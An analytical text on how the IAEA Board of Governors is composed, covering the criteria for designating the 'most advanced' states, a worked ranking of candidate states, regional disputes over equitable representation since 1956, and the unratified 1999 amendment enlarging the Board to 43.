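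According to Mayhew, Belgium proposed three categories of seats, based on generating capacity, fuel-cycle activity and a state's "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology". An outsider can check capacity and fuel-cycle plants, but "manifold interests" is at least as vague as "most advanced". Belgium also had its own reason to want new criteria, because it had lost the Congo and its uranium. Its proposal was one of eight under consideration by February 1970. Most governments preferred a revised Italian draft, which kept the old wording.

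In June 1982 Spain proposed dropping the phrase. Under its text, reprinted in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1983), the Board would designate the states in each area with "the greatest nuclear power generating capacity" at the end of the previous year, according to information the Agency had verified. Each area could have one such seat, plus its number of member states divided by a factor of at least four, rounded to the nearest whole number.

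According to a 1987 Argentine paper printed in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, the agency had 23 members in Western Europe and 27 in Africa. With a factor of four, Western Europe could have had seven designated seats instead of its four. Africa could have had eight, but South Africa was the only African state with a nuclear power station. Spain said it wanted to solve the problem of several Western European states being equally advanced. It also stood to gain, because it was bringing new reactors into service in those years.

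Generating capacity has merits as a test, because the Agency already collects the figures and a government cannot easily exaggerate the size of a power station. But capacity measures how much nuclear power a state has, not how advanced its technology is. A state can add capacity by buying reactors abroad and having the seller train the operators. A state with good research but no power stations, such as Australia, scores zero. Spain's draft also merged Australia's area with the Far East, where Japan and South Korea had reactors, so Australia would have lost its designated seat.

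Other governments tried to make the ranking matter less. In 1986 Italy and its co-sponsors proposed that the Board choose 17 members "from among the most advanced", with a fixed number for each area. The Board would not have had to show that a state it designated was more advanced than those it passed over. Argentina's paper would have barred any region from holding as many as half of the designated seats. Argentina calculated that this would limit Western Europe and North America, taken together, to seven of the 15 seats.

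In 1988 a working group chaired by Brazil examined six ways of sharing out the Board's seats. As Mayhew lists them, they were:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of source material
- assessed financial contribution to the Agency

Only three of these concern nuclear technology. All six divide seats among areas, so none of them identifies the most advanced state in an area. They also favor different areas. Counting member states helps Africa and hurts North America, while counting reactors does the reverse. The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the standard for the Board's composition.

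### Points for the candidates

An alternative to relying on a single factor is to combine several in a scoring system. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) reproduces a complete system from an unofficial paper, to which the Belgian delegation drew attention in May 1995. Three assessors, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, drew it up in 1989. They based it on a 1977 assessment and took account of suggestions from "countries competing for designation".

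This system gives a state a mark of up to seven in each of seven fields and multiplies each mark by a weight. Nuclear power production (with the industry behind it) and the fuel cycle each have a weight of seven. Safety and research have five each, international collaboration and other nuclear applications three each, and natural uranium one.

The weights add up to 31, so a state with full marks would score 217 points, only seven of them from uranium. One extra mark for reactors is worth as much as seven marks for uranium. This weighting is a reasonable view of what makes a country technically advanced, but it is hard to reconcile with the Statute, because the production of source materials is the only activity that Article VI names.

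The assessors added that small differences in the totals meant nothing and that the Board should treat countries with similar totals as equal. This was sensible, and it is a better defence of the exchanges between Argentina and Brazil than the wording of the Statute. But it also means that the scores cannot settle close contests, which are the ones the Board would need them for.

The Philippines submitted a different scheme in April 1995, written by the director of its nuclear research institute. It had 13 unweighted criteria. The ability to make nuclear weapons did not count, because the Agency deals with peaceful uses. A state with a working repository for high-level waste would get high marks, and a state that did not comply with agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not count as advanced at all. The consultations produced no agreement on any criterion in either paper.

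### What each government wanted to count

In November 1993 the IAEA asked all members for written comments on Article VI, and its *Article VI of the Statute* (1994) reprints the two dozen replies. South Korea wrote that the criterion "lacks clarity", and Chile called it vague.

Governments tended to suggest replacement criteria that matched what they had. South Korea, which had built a large reactor industry, wanted the Board to look for skill in designing, building and operating power plants. Ukraine pointed to its 14 reactors and its second place among the former Soviet republics in nuclear electricity. India listed expertise in the whole fuel cycle and the total number of scientists and technicians, and thought population should also count towards Board membership. Egypt wanted to add membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined, and a state's political importance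 in its region.

Mexico wanted transparent criteria so that designated members would have the support of the states in their region that were not on the Board. It also proposed to include punctual payment and support for non-proliferation among the criteria. The Philippines wrote in 1994 that designation was "outmoded and undemocratic" and should end, but a year later it drafted criteria for designation.

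Some members worried less about the criteria than about how the Board applied them. In June 1994 the Board asked a working group whether its practice of designating states in alphabetical order conformed to Article VI. An alphabetical list does not show that anyone compared the states on it. The 1995 consultations nevertheless concluded that the practice was satisfactory for the time being.

South Korea disagreed, telling the Board in September 1995 that designation was subject to "vested interests" and that the Board had failed to adjust to changes in the nuclear industry. According to the record of that debate, an addendum also called *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), Fügen Ok, the Turkish ambassador who had led the consultations, did not want the Agency's staff to settle the criteria either. She considered this a "highly political task". By then the Board had decided to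 give the question to an expert group open to any member state.

### The expert group's list

Two Japanese ambassadors, Akao and then Ikeda, led the expert group's consultations from 1995 to 1997. The consultations produced a list of criteria under seven headings, each with indicators. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) prints the list in full. The table gives some of the indicators, with the weight the 1989 system gave to the nearest equivalent.

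| Heading | Examples of indicators | Weight in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear reactors | Number and capacity of power reactors; years of operating experience; ability to design and build reactors | 7 |
| 2. Source material and the fuel cycle | Uranium production; enrichment capacity; tonnes reprocessed a year; permanent waste storage | 7 (fuel cycle), 1 (uranium) |
| 3. Radiation protection and nuclear safety | Effective and independent regulator; adherence to safety conventions; staff training | 5 |
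| 4. Research and development | Published papers; patents; research budget; researchers with doctorates | 5 |
| 5. Nuclear applications | Radioisotopes produced and used; uses in medicine, agriculture and hydrology | 3 |
| 6. Contribution to international collaboration | Foreign trainees received; experts lent to the Agency; payments to the Agency (disputed) | 3 |
| 7. Safeguards and non-proliferation (disputed) | Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty; comprehensive safeguards agreement; commitment to disarmament | part of collaboration |

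The full list has about 70 indicators, which the group sorted by how easily they could be measured. About half are quantities that anyone could count if the statistics exist, such as the number of reactors or patents. Nearly all the rest need a yes-or-no answer or a grade. The group thought only two, a state's commitments to promoting peaceful uses and to universal nuclear disarmament, would be difficult to evaluate at all.

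All the safety indicators need a grade, so a Board that relied only on countable facts would leave safety out. In early 1986, for example, it would have credited the Soviet Union with the capacity of the Chernobyl power station and ignored how the plant was run.

The experts disagreed on whether to include two items, so they put question marks against them. One was financial contributions to the Agency, which is only part of the sixth heading. Governments had also been unable to agree on contributions in 1956, and payments reflect a state's wealth and goodwill more than its technology.

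The other was the whole of the seventh heading. A strict reading of it would have counted against the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and India. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the first five, which it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material, and India remains outside the treaty. There is still a case for including the heading, because the Board oversees inspections and a state's own record on them is relevant to whether it should have a seat. But that record has little to do with whether the state's technology is advanced.

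The Chair of the Board reported "a fair measure of support" for the list. Agreeing on weights was harder. Any government can accept that safety is relevant without giving anything up, but whether safety gets a weight of five or one may decide which state gets a seat. Each government could work out roughly where it would rank under a given set of weights before agreeing to it.

The list gives no weights, so anyone who simply added up the indicators would weight each area by the number of indicators it happens to have. The fuel cycle has about 20 and uranium production has one. Power plants have five, but these overlap heavily, since a state with many reactors will usually also have a large capacity and long operating experience.

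### Guidelines without weights

In April 1997 the Chair wrote that agreement on weights was not "absolutely necessary or perhaps even possible", and proposed that the outgoing Board use the list as guidelines when it designated members.

The guidelines would have been a modest improvement, because a state that the Board had passed over could have asked which indicators its rival led on, and the Board would have had some difficulty refusing to answer. But there were 70 indicators and no weights, and most states with a serious nuclear programme can find something in which they lead a competitor. States could therefore have argued about a designation more easily, but would have found it no easier to show that one was wrong.

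The Board never applied the guidelines. The Chair had tied them to changes in the Board's size and to a list of the states in each area, and no part of the package was to apply until an amendment of the Statute entered into force. In June 1997 the Board postponed the discussion until September, and the African Group and Morocco had their own amendments. Mayhew reports that the General Conference that autumn welcomed all three proposals but endorsed none. The guidelines failed with the rest of the package, although the Board could probably have adopted them separately, since they only concerned how it used a power it already had.

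### A worked ranking

A small example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. It compares five states that have designated seats (France, Canada, India, Germany and Australia) with three that do not (South Korea, Ukraine and Kazakhstan). The figures are approximate values for the mid-2020s rather than official statistics, and are used only to rank the states. The fuel-cycle column counts how many of four stages (conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing) a state carries out on its own territory, at any scale. Ranks are in brackets, and tied states share the average of the places they occupy.

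| State | Designated seat | Reactor capacity, gigawatts | Fuel-cycle stages | Uranium output, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | yes | 63 (1) | 4 (1.5) | 0 (7) |
| South Korea | no | 26 (2) | 1 (5.5) | 0 (7) |
| Canada | yes | 13 (3.5) | 2 (3.5) | 14,000 (2) |
| Ukraine | no | 13 (3.5) | 0 (7.5) | 300 (5) |
| India | yes | 8 (5) | 4 (1.5) | 500 (4) |
| Germany | yes | 0 (7) | 2 (3.5) | 0 (7) |
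| Australia | yes | 0 (7) | 0 (7.5) | 4,600 (3) |
| Kazakhstan | no | 0 (7) | 1 (5.5) | 23,000 (1) |

The next table averages the ranks in two ways. The first uses the 1989 weights for these three fields (seven for reactors, seven for the fuel cycle and one for uranium). The second weights all three equally, which one could defend because the Statute expressly mentions source materials. A lower average is better.

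| State | Average rank, 1989 weights | Place | Average rank, equal weights | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.6 | 1 | 3.2 | 2 |
| India | 3.3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Canada | 3.4 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 4.0 | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Germany | 5.4 | 5 | 5.8 | 7= |
| Ukraine | 5.5 | 6 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Kazakhstan | 5.9 | 7 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Australia | 7.0 | 8 | 5.8 | 7= |

France, India and Canada take the top three places under both sets of weights. Below them, the ranking depends heavily on the weights. Under equal weights, where uranium counts as much as reactors, Kazakhstan climbs from seventh to fourth and Germany drops from fifth to joint last. If these eight states were competing for five seats, South Korea, which has no designated seat now, would replace Australia under either set of weights. Under equal weights, Kazakhstan would also replace Germany. Ukraine would miss out under both,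 but under the 1989 weights it is so close to Germany that the assessors that year would have called them equal.

The example is unfair to some states. It leaves out safety, research and applications, which together with collaboration make up more than half of the 1989 weights. Australia would do better if these were included, because it has a modern research reactor and produces medical radioisotopes. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between states. France's lead over South Korea in capacity is many times larger than Canada's lead over India. Similarly, in a count of stages, France's very large reprocessing plant counts the same as a small one.

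Even the reactor figures depend on choices about what to count. Ukraine's 13 gigawatts include the six reactors at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022 and which no longer generate electricity. Without them, Ukraine has about as much capacity as India, and under the 1989 weights it falls level with Kazakhstan.

Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, but it still enriches uranium and makes fuel. Under the expert group's list, it would also get credit for its total operating experience and its ability to decommission old plants. The list doesn't specify how long a state can keep getting credit for past experience.

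The same three measures do not explain why Italy replaced the Netherlands in 2026. The Netherlands has a power reactor and a large enrichment plant. Italy closed its last power reactors in 1990 and has no enrichment plant. Neither country mines uranium. The Netherlands ranks higher however the measures are weighted, so Italy would have to base its claim on something else, such as research or manufacturing components.

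### Advanced outright, in an area or per head

The worked ranking compares states regardless of region, as the Board must when it picks the ten. For an area seat, a state only has to be ahead of the others in its area, so Australia can come last or joint last in the example and still have a secure seat. It leads South East Asia and the Pacific because it has a research reactor and uranium, and no state in the area has an operating power reactor.

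South Korea has the opposite problem. China and Japan are among the ten, so the Far East has no area seat for South Korea to win, and it would have to displace one of the ten. Ukraine is in a similar position because Russia, which is in its area, is among the ten. So is Kazakhstan, because no area group has admitted it.

In 1995 some members suggested increasing the ten seats to twelve, with a gentlemen's agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would fill the new places, so that nobody had to be removed. Five delegations supported a plan like this, according to the IAEA report on the consultations. It would have worked much as the amendment for China had, except that governments would have agreed on the names before the Board compared any countries.

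The Chair's 1997 package, by contrast, would have abolished the worldwide group and divided all designated seats among the areas in fixed numbers. The Board would still have had to compare South Korea with its neighbours, but no longer with Germany.

A third way to compare states is per person. The expert group's list includes generating capacity per person, and the Philippine scheme used the number of nuclear workers and nuclear medicine centres per million people. This changes the order of states. Finland has about 0.8 kilowatts of nuclear capacity per person, against about 0.3 in the United States, 0.04 in China and less than 0.01 in India.

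Per-capita figures show how much a society relies on nuclear technology, and that reliance could be a good reason to give it a say in the rules, but they are a poor guide to expertise. India's population of more than a billion lowers its per-capita figures without making its nuclear engineers any less knowledgeable. Total capacity is not a good guide to expertise either, since it partly reflects a country's size and demand for electricity.

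The phrase "advanced in the technology" is best read as referring to the most difficult things a state can do, regardless of scale. But states excel at different things. Finland bought its large reactors from abroad, but it has built the first permanent underground repository for spent fuel, which neither France nor the United States has done. Finland would have scored highly for the repository under the Philippine scheme, while South Korea's proposal would have favored countries that can design reactors.

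## Equal treatment of regions and the complaints of African and Middle Eastern states

Article VI requires the General Conference to consider "equitable representation on the Board as a whole" for the eight areas when it elects Board members, but does not define "equitable". African and Middle Eastern states have complained since 1956 that they have too few seats. Governments have enlarged the Board twice, largely in response, yet an African state now waits much longer for a seat than it did in the 1970s.

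### Ways to measure equitable representation

The simplest test of equal treatment compares an area's share of Board seats with its share of the Agency's members. Another measures the proportion of an area's members that sit on the Board. Both always identify the same areas as underrepresented, but the second makes areas of different sizes easier to compare.

Governments may care more about how long they have to wait between terms. If a group of states takes equal turns at two-year seats, the average wait in years is twice the number of states per seat, minus the two years each state serves. Twelve states sharing three seats would each wait six years. This excludes designated members, which do not have to wait. The figure is only an average, since larger states in an area tend to get more than their share of turns.

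None of these tests covers a state that cannot stand for election because no area group has admitted it. An area can even look better represented because it has kept other states out.

### An unwritten promise

At the New York conference on the Statute in 1956, Africa and the Middle East formed a single area with one guaranteed elected seat. Few African states were independent then. Ghana's delegate later recalled that Africa "had been all but non-existent for the rest of the world" until about 1957.

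Liberia proposed splitting the area in two so that each half would have a seat. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed keeping one area but giving it two seats. Mexico warned that if their amendment passed, Latin America would ask for something similar. Both amendments failed, although South Africa's delegate said in 1961 that the vote on the four-state amendment had been a tie.

The first Board had ten elected seats. Seven went to the areas other than North America, one each, and the remaining three were floating seats that any area could win. According to Mayhew, South Africa told the Board in 1961 that the twelve states that negotiated the Statute had an understanding that two of the floating seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. This "gentlemen's agreement" was unwritten, and South Africa conceded that not all governments had committed themselves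 to it.

The agreement failed at the first election, in October 1957. Egypt won the guaranteed seat for Africa and the Middle East, but Morocco, the area's candidate for a floating seat, lost. Guatemala and Peru won the two floating seats that Latin America expected, but the third, which Africa and the Middle East had expected, went to Turkey, a member of the Western European group. South Africa said that this had created "a psychological situation of mistrust".

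An agreement among twelve governments was a weak guarantee because the whole membership voted in the election, and the twelve could promise only their own votes.

### Seats without a vote

In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment that would improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa, which had nothing to lose because it held a designated seat, proposed two more elected seats. Argentina feared that Latin America would lose out and proposed two more designated seats instead, one for each area. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but did not submit a formal text.

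Iraq and Mexico worked out the formula that passed. It raised the number of elected members from ten to twelve and guaranteed three seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East together. Every member of the Board except Argentina supported it, though Canada did so "without enthusiasm".

The General Conference approved the amendment by acclamation in 1961. At the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The amendment could not take effect until enough states had accepted it, so the United Kingdom proposed that in the meantime the Board invite two African states to take part in its meetings with all the rights of members except the vote. Some members objected that this was "second-class membership", but none voted against the proposal. Ghana and Tunisia took up the invitation in September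 1962, after another election in which no African state had won a seat.

Their presence let African governments join the discussions but could not change the result of a vote. The amendment mattered more because it put into the Statute what had previously depended on goodwill. It entered into force on 31 January 1963, according to the Statute. After that year's General Conference, Congo, Iran and Morocco held the area's three elected seats.

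### The enlargement of 1973

Decolonisation soon made the new numbers look small as well. The Agency grew from 75 members in 1963 to 103 in 1973, and most of the new members were from Africa and Asia. In 1968, a United Nations conference of states without nuclear weapons recommended that the Board should reflect "the views of a broad spectrum of the developing countries".

The United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time) proposed the most radical plan, a 31-member Board with four seats for nuclear-weapon states and 12 for Asia and Africa. The Soviet Union also favoured 31 members, arguing that a smaller Board would give developing countries more weight. In 1970, the General Conference instead approved the revised Italian proposal for a larger Board, by 54 votes to nine with 13 abstentions. It took effect on 1 June 1973.

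The amendment made Africa a separate area with four elected seats and combined the Middle East and South Asia into an area with two. It also created two floating seats closed to Europe and Latin America, so the outcome of 1957 could not recur. Because Article VI bars immediate re-election only within the same category, a state leaving an area seat could move straight to a floating one. The United States noted in 1977 that some members had done this.

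African and Asian governments still thought they had done badly. By Nigeria's count, Latin America had gained two Agency members since 1963 and Western Europe three, and each region had received two more seats. Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had together gained 16 members and received three more seats.

### The 1977 proposal

In February 1977, less than four years after the enlargement took effect, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for another, and Bangladesh joined them as a sponsor. They wanted to raise Africa's elected seats from four to seven and those of the Middle East and South Asia (MESA) from two to four, which would have expanded the Board from 34 members to 39. They also wanted to end the ban on immediate re-election. By late September, IAEA documents listed 16 more African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states as sponsors.

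According to the IAEA papers on the proposal, Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members but about 15% of the seats, and MESA had 16 members and about 10% of the seats. Only 21% of African members and 23% of MESA members were on the Board, compared with 37% in the other six areas combined. Pakistan's delegate said that the average interval between terms was over nine years in the two areas and less than six elsewhere. The sponsors' figures are consistent with this. In the two areas, 39 states shared seven elected seats, an average wait of 9.1 years between terms. Elsewhere, 58 states shared 15 seats, an average wait of 5.7 years.

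These calculations depend partly on whether one counts designated seats. Without them, the gap between the two areas and the rest shrinks from 15 percentage points to eight. Pakistan argued that they should count, since the Statute refers to the Board "as a whole". This reading seems right, and it means that the designated seats accounted for nearly half of the imbalance. The sponsors nevertheless did not try to change them. Pakistan said that one could question whether it was proper to reserve over a third of the Board for advanced states, but that the sponsors preferred not to challenge a privilege as old as the Agency.

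The proposal to allow re-election was harder to defend. The United Kingdom pointed out that asking for more seats implied that many states wanted to serve, while asking for re-election implied that those states were content to let the same few serve repeatedly. Nigeria had argued the day before that an area might have good reason to keep a particular member, such as a country with uranium to sell, on the Board. But every state that stayed on would have made its neighbours wait longer for a seat, and the sponsors were already complaining about the wait.

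### The same figures in 2026

The table repeats the calculation for 2026. The new membership figures are approximate and cover the Agency's 181 members by area group, leaving out the 12 states that belong to no group, according to Mayhew. As in the sponsors' figures, each floating seat counts as a third of a seat for each of the three areas that can win it. This gives Africa an average of 5⅓ seats and MESA 3⅔, the same as in 1977.

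| Area | Members, 1977 | Members, 2026 | Share of members on the Board, 1977 | Share of members on the Board, 2026 | Average wait, 1977 | Average wait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 | about 50 | 21% | 11% | 9 years | 21 years |
| MESA | 16 | about 16 | 23% | 23% | 9 years | 9 years |
| Other six areas | 68 | about 103 | 37% | 25% | 6 years | 10 years |

The two areas no longer have the same case for more seats. Africa's membership has doubled without any increase in its seats. It now has about 28% of the Agency's members and, on the 2026–2027 Board, five of the 35 seats, or 14%. To have the same share of its members on the Board as the other six areas, it would need 12 or 13 seats. Even with the three extra seats it asked for in 1977, only 17% of its members would now be on the Board.

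MESA has hardly grown, and the other areas' seats per member have fallen to its level. It has about 9% of the Agency's members and 11% of the seats on the present Board. Latin America (about 32 members and six seats) and Eastern Europe (about 23 members and four seats) now have fewer seats per member than MESA.

MESA's figures look good partly because the group does not include every state that could belong to it. An informal paper that Mayhew describes suggested adding Bahrain, Nepal, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. With 20 members instead of 16, the group would have 18% of its members on the Board, and the average wait would rise to about 12 years. Existing members therefore have a reason to keep the group small.

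### Technology, money and uranium

The United States opposed the 1977 proposal, arguing that equity was not only a matter of geography. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (1978), the US delegate told the General Conference in September 1977 that a region's advancement in nuclear technology should count too, including its electricity generation, fuel cycle, research, international cooperation and uranium production. He also wanted to consider financial contributions. The 14 Board members from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe paid more than 80% of the assessed contributions to the Agency's budget, while Africa and MESA already had nine seats.

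Bangladesh's delegate replied that this was "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution", one based on how much technical knowledge a state had. He also said that Western democracies did not distribute representation according to wealth.

Niger's delegate said it would be "absurd" if the regions with the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the Board. The delegate was exaggerating, because the United States and Canada were also large producers. But it was a fair reply to the American argument, since the United States had just included uranium mining in its list of what made a region advanced.

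Argentina made the best legal point, which was that the Statute already rewards advanced states with designated seats, so there is no reason to reward them again when sharing out the elected ones. Doing so would also have disadvantaged the states that the elected seats were meant for, which had no prospect of designation.

The Philippines based its case on the Board's role in safeguards. The safeguards budget had grown tenfold since 1970, the Board decided how to apply safeguards, and inspectors applied them mainly in developing countries. Belgium drew the opposite conclusion from the growth of safeguards. It said that preventing the military use of nuclear energy had become the Agency's first task and that the most advanced states carried the heaviest responsibilities. It admitted that the distribution of seats was "slightly unfavourable" to the two areas, but wanted to keep the existing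 balance.

Canada suggested instead counting only the members with permanent missions in Vienna, and said the Board had room for more than half of them. This is a reasonable measure of how many active governments the Board included, but it favours countries that can afford a mission there. A government might also be more willing to pay for a mission if it had a better chance of a seat.

### Why the proposal stalled

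The Soviet Union opposed the enlargement in a statement to the Board that France and the United States endorsed, so the dispute did not split along Cold War lines. The Soviet delegate argued that about a third of the membership was already on the Board, that this was "an optimum percentage", and that concessions to two areas would prompt demands from others.

The sponsors needed a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, but their two areas had only 41 of its 110 members. In 1978 they reduced their request to one more seat for each area, but still could not win general agreement. The Conference asked the Board to consider the matter further, and repeated the request year after year. Senegal pointed out that the 1970 amendment had passed by a vote, so those who now insisted on unanimity were asking for more than the rules required.

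By 1987 the sponsors' potential allies had claims of their own. In the debate printed in the IAEA's *Record of the Fifty-Second Meeting* (1988), Cuba called the demand well founded but thought it unrealistic to expect an amendment for only two areas. Brazil said it had traditionally supported the African states but could accept nothing that might harm Latin America. Italy and Spain wanted to revise Article VI as a whole, which would have let them seek more seats for Western Europe. Egypt, which was asking only for further consultations, said it was amazed. In 1984 the same governments had made room for China without debate, but no other state lost a seat as a result, and the change did not reopen the question of how seats were divided among the areas.

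Another, less public obstacle was probably that some states wanted to keep enough votes to block decisions. In 1985 Belgium praised a Spanish plan for a 44-member Board because it kept this "blocking third", and Belgium thought no proposal could succeed otherwise. These states were presumably the Western states and their allies. North America, Western Europe, Japan and Australia had 12 of the 34 seats in 1977, just enough to defeat a budget, which needs two-thirds of the votes. They would have been two votes short on a Board of 39. Even the reduced request of 1978, which meant a Board of 36, would have left them one short.

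On these figures, the Western states would have lost their veto over the budget if Africa and MESA had gained a few more seats. This was a stronger reason to resist than any loss of efficiency. It also explains why several Western states could support a much larger enlargement that gave them more seats too.

### The case for and against 44 members

That larger enlargement was Italy's 1986 proposal, co-sponsored by Belgium, Spain and Sweden and later by Portugal. It would have given Africa eight seats in all, MESA five, and Western Europe 11 instead of eight. The same Western states and allies would then have held 15 of the 44 seats, again exactly enough to defeat a budget.

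The proposal would have helped Africa and MESA but still left them with fewer seats per member than Western Europe. Argentina's 1987 count, reprinted by the IAEA, lists 27 members in Africa, 15 in MESA and 23 in Western Europe. The proposal would have put 30% of Africa's members on the Board, 33% of MESA's and 48% of Western Europe's.

In 1987, an American delegate argued against a 44-member Board in a paper for a working group. Consulting 35 governments before each series of meetings already strained the Board's Chair. With more members able to delay agreement, the Board would settle more questions by vote instead of by consensus. Groups of states would do more of the bargaining, leaving individual governments with less influence. Meetings would cost more and last longer. A Board that included about half of the Agency's "genuinely active membership" might also start to behave like a legislature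 and weaken the General Conference.

Italy and its co-sponsors replied that the Board's powers already made it much more than an executive committee, so it should reflect the interests of the whole membership. They also argued that a larger Board would take some of the pressure off the Chair, because more governments could take part in formal meetings on technical questions and settle disagreements there instead of in long private consultations.

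The co-sponsors were more convincing about the Board's powers than about the Chair's workload. Nine more governments would be unlikely to make consultations easier unless the Board also changed how it worked. But the American paper offered no evidence that enlargement would do serious harm. The Board had already grown from 23 members to 34, and Egypt had told the Board in 1977 that it was working better than ever. Nigeria had listed larger governing bodies elsewhere in the United Nations system, including a 56-member body at the International Labour Organisation.

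Later events have also weakened the argument about consensus by showing that political disputes can end it on a Board of any size. The Board has not grown since 1984, yet it had to vote on Iran in September 2026.

Views on the right size for the Board also changed over time. In 1977, the Soviet Union defended the existing size because it amounted to about a third of the Agency's membership. In 1994, according to an IAEA record, Russia told the Board that 35 members was "the optimum" and that the number should not grow automatically with the Agency. The Board now has 35 members, or 19% of the Agency's membership, whereas a third would be about 60.

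Nigeria complained in the same 1994 debate that Article VI preserved "the balance of interests at the end of the Second World War". It argued that simply adding seats would perpetuate existing inequities, and asked for a new formula. This demand went further than the request Nigeria had sponsored in 1977. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 members, but the change has never taken effect.

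### Iran's criticism

Since 2015 Iran has objected to the designated seats themselves. It raised the matter in the General Conference's committee under an agenda item on the Agency's efficiency and effectiveness. According to Mayhew, Iran argued that the "quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states left the General Conference, the more representative body, subordinate to the Board.

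The United Kingdom answered that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body", which describes the arrangement Iran was complaining about but doesn't justify it. A better defence would have been that the Board needs states with technical knowledge and continuous experience. The United States said the 1999 amendment was the proper way to change the Board's composition. This was a fair answer to anyone who wanted more elected seats, but the amendment would also raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18, so it does not address Iran's objection.

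The Board had been investigating Iran's nuclear programme for years, which gave Iran reasons to dislike it but does not make Iran's criticism wrong. Ending designation would not help all regions equally. If the General Conference elected all 35 members and shared out the seats by the size of each area, Africa would have about ten, double its present number, and MESA, Iran's own area, would have about three, one fewer than now. However, Iran could compete for all of MESA's seats, whereas one of the present four always goes to India.

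## The 1999 amendment and the states that belong to no area

The amendment the General Conference approved on 1 October 1999 would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. It takes effect only when two-thirds of the Agency's members have accepted it and the Board and the Conference have agreed on a list that puts every member in one of the eight areas. By late 2026 neither had happened. The amendment is slightly further from the acceptances it needs than it was in 2007. No list exists, partly because Arab states refuse to have Israel in MESA and partly because the area groups have been slow to admit other newcomers.

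### What each area would gain

The table compares the present Article VI with the amended text in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999). The table divides each floating seat equally among the areas that can win it.

| Area | Designated seats, now and amended | Elected seats, now and amended | Total, now and amended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 |
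| Latin America | 1 → 2 | 5 → 4½ | 6 → 6½ | ½ |
| Western Europe | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4⅔ | 8 → 8⅔ | ⅔ |
| Eastern Europe | 1 → 2 | 3 → 4⅙ | 4 → 6⅙ | 2⅙ |
| Africa | 1 → 2 | 4⅓ → 5 | 5⅓ → 7 | 1⅔ |
| MESA | 1 → 2 | 2⅔ → 3⅔ | 3⅔ → 5⅔ | 2 |
| SEAP | 1 → 1 | 1⅔ → 2 | 2⅔ → 3 | ⅓ |
| Far East | 2 → 3 | 1⅓ → 1 | 3⅓ → 4 | ⅔ |
| **All areas** | **13 → 18** | **22 → 25** | **35 → 43** | **8** |

The amended article has three floating seats. Two are open to Western Europe, Eastern Europe and MESA. Latin America and Eastern Europe would take turns in the third, starting with Latin America, under a decision of the same day that is also called *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999).

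Eastern Europe would gain the most, because the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had created many new members there. Latin America would trade an elected seat for a second designated one, so Argentina and Brazil could both hold designated seats every year. One of the two now usually occupies an elected seat, which leaves about four for the other states in the area. Under the amendment, those states would share 4½.

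The amendment would have helped Africa reasonably well if it had taken effect quickly. A draft list from 1997 names 27 African members, and seven seats would have put 26% of them on the Board. Africa now has about 50 members, so seven seats would cover only 14%. The average wait for an elected seat would fall from 21 years to 17. MESA has about 18 members now that it has admitted Bahrain and Nepal, and the amendment would put 31% of them on the Board. The two areas campaigned together for more seats in 1977, but the amendment would now help MESA far more.

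### From one ranking to eight

Under the amended text, the outgoing Board still designates "the eighteen members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", but the text also fixes how many of the 18 must come from each area. The Board could follow both rules literally only if the world's 18 most advanced states happened to be distributed that way. In practice, the Board would follow the fixed numbers and look for the two most advanced states in Africa, the four most advanced in Western Europe and so on.

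The worldwide group of ten would therefore disappear, although this is not obvious from the wording. It was clearer in the drafts of 1997 and 1998, which called for members designated "on the basis of advancement". In September 1999 the Board restored the words "most advanced" to stay close to the existing Statute, according to its report to the Conference.

With fixed numbers, the Board would not have to compare states from different areas. South Korea would only have to be among the top three in the Far East, which it plainly is. Ukraine could expect the second Eastern European seat. Pakistan would be a strong candidate in MESA and Egypt in Africa. The size of the Board would also be fixed at 43.

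The drawback is that seats could no longer move from one area to another when the technology did. Western Europe would keep its four designated seats even if more of its members followed Germany and Italy in closing their reactors. The Far East could not get a fourth seat, however many reactors it built, unless governments amended the Statute again.

The Board also revived the 1997 indicators in September 1999 and approved them as a reference for designations. But it decided that they would take effect only once the amendment was in force, and that not every indicator had to count for every candidate.

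### How 41 seats became 43

The Chair's 1997 package, which Canada submitted as a formal amendment, would have enlarged the Board to 41 members. It would have added one designated seat each for Latin America, Eastern Europe, MESA and the Far East, bringing the number of designated seats to 17, and raised the number of elected seats to 24. Africa would have gained only elected seats.

The African Group also wanted a second designated seat. Its draft, which Sudan submitted, proposed 18 designated and 24 elected members. A Moroccan draft from 1995 proposed 45 members. It kept the ten most advanced states as a separate group and added eight that were "more advanced within their regions". It would also have let elected members serve a second consecutive term. The IAEA report that prints all three drafts also contains the Chair's proposed list of states by area, which accompanied the package.

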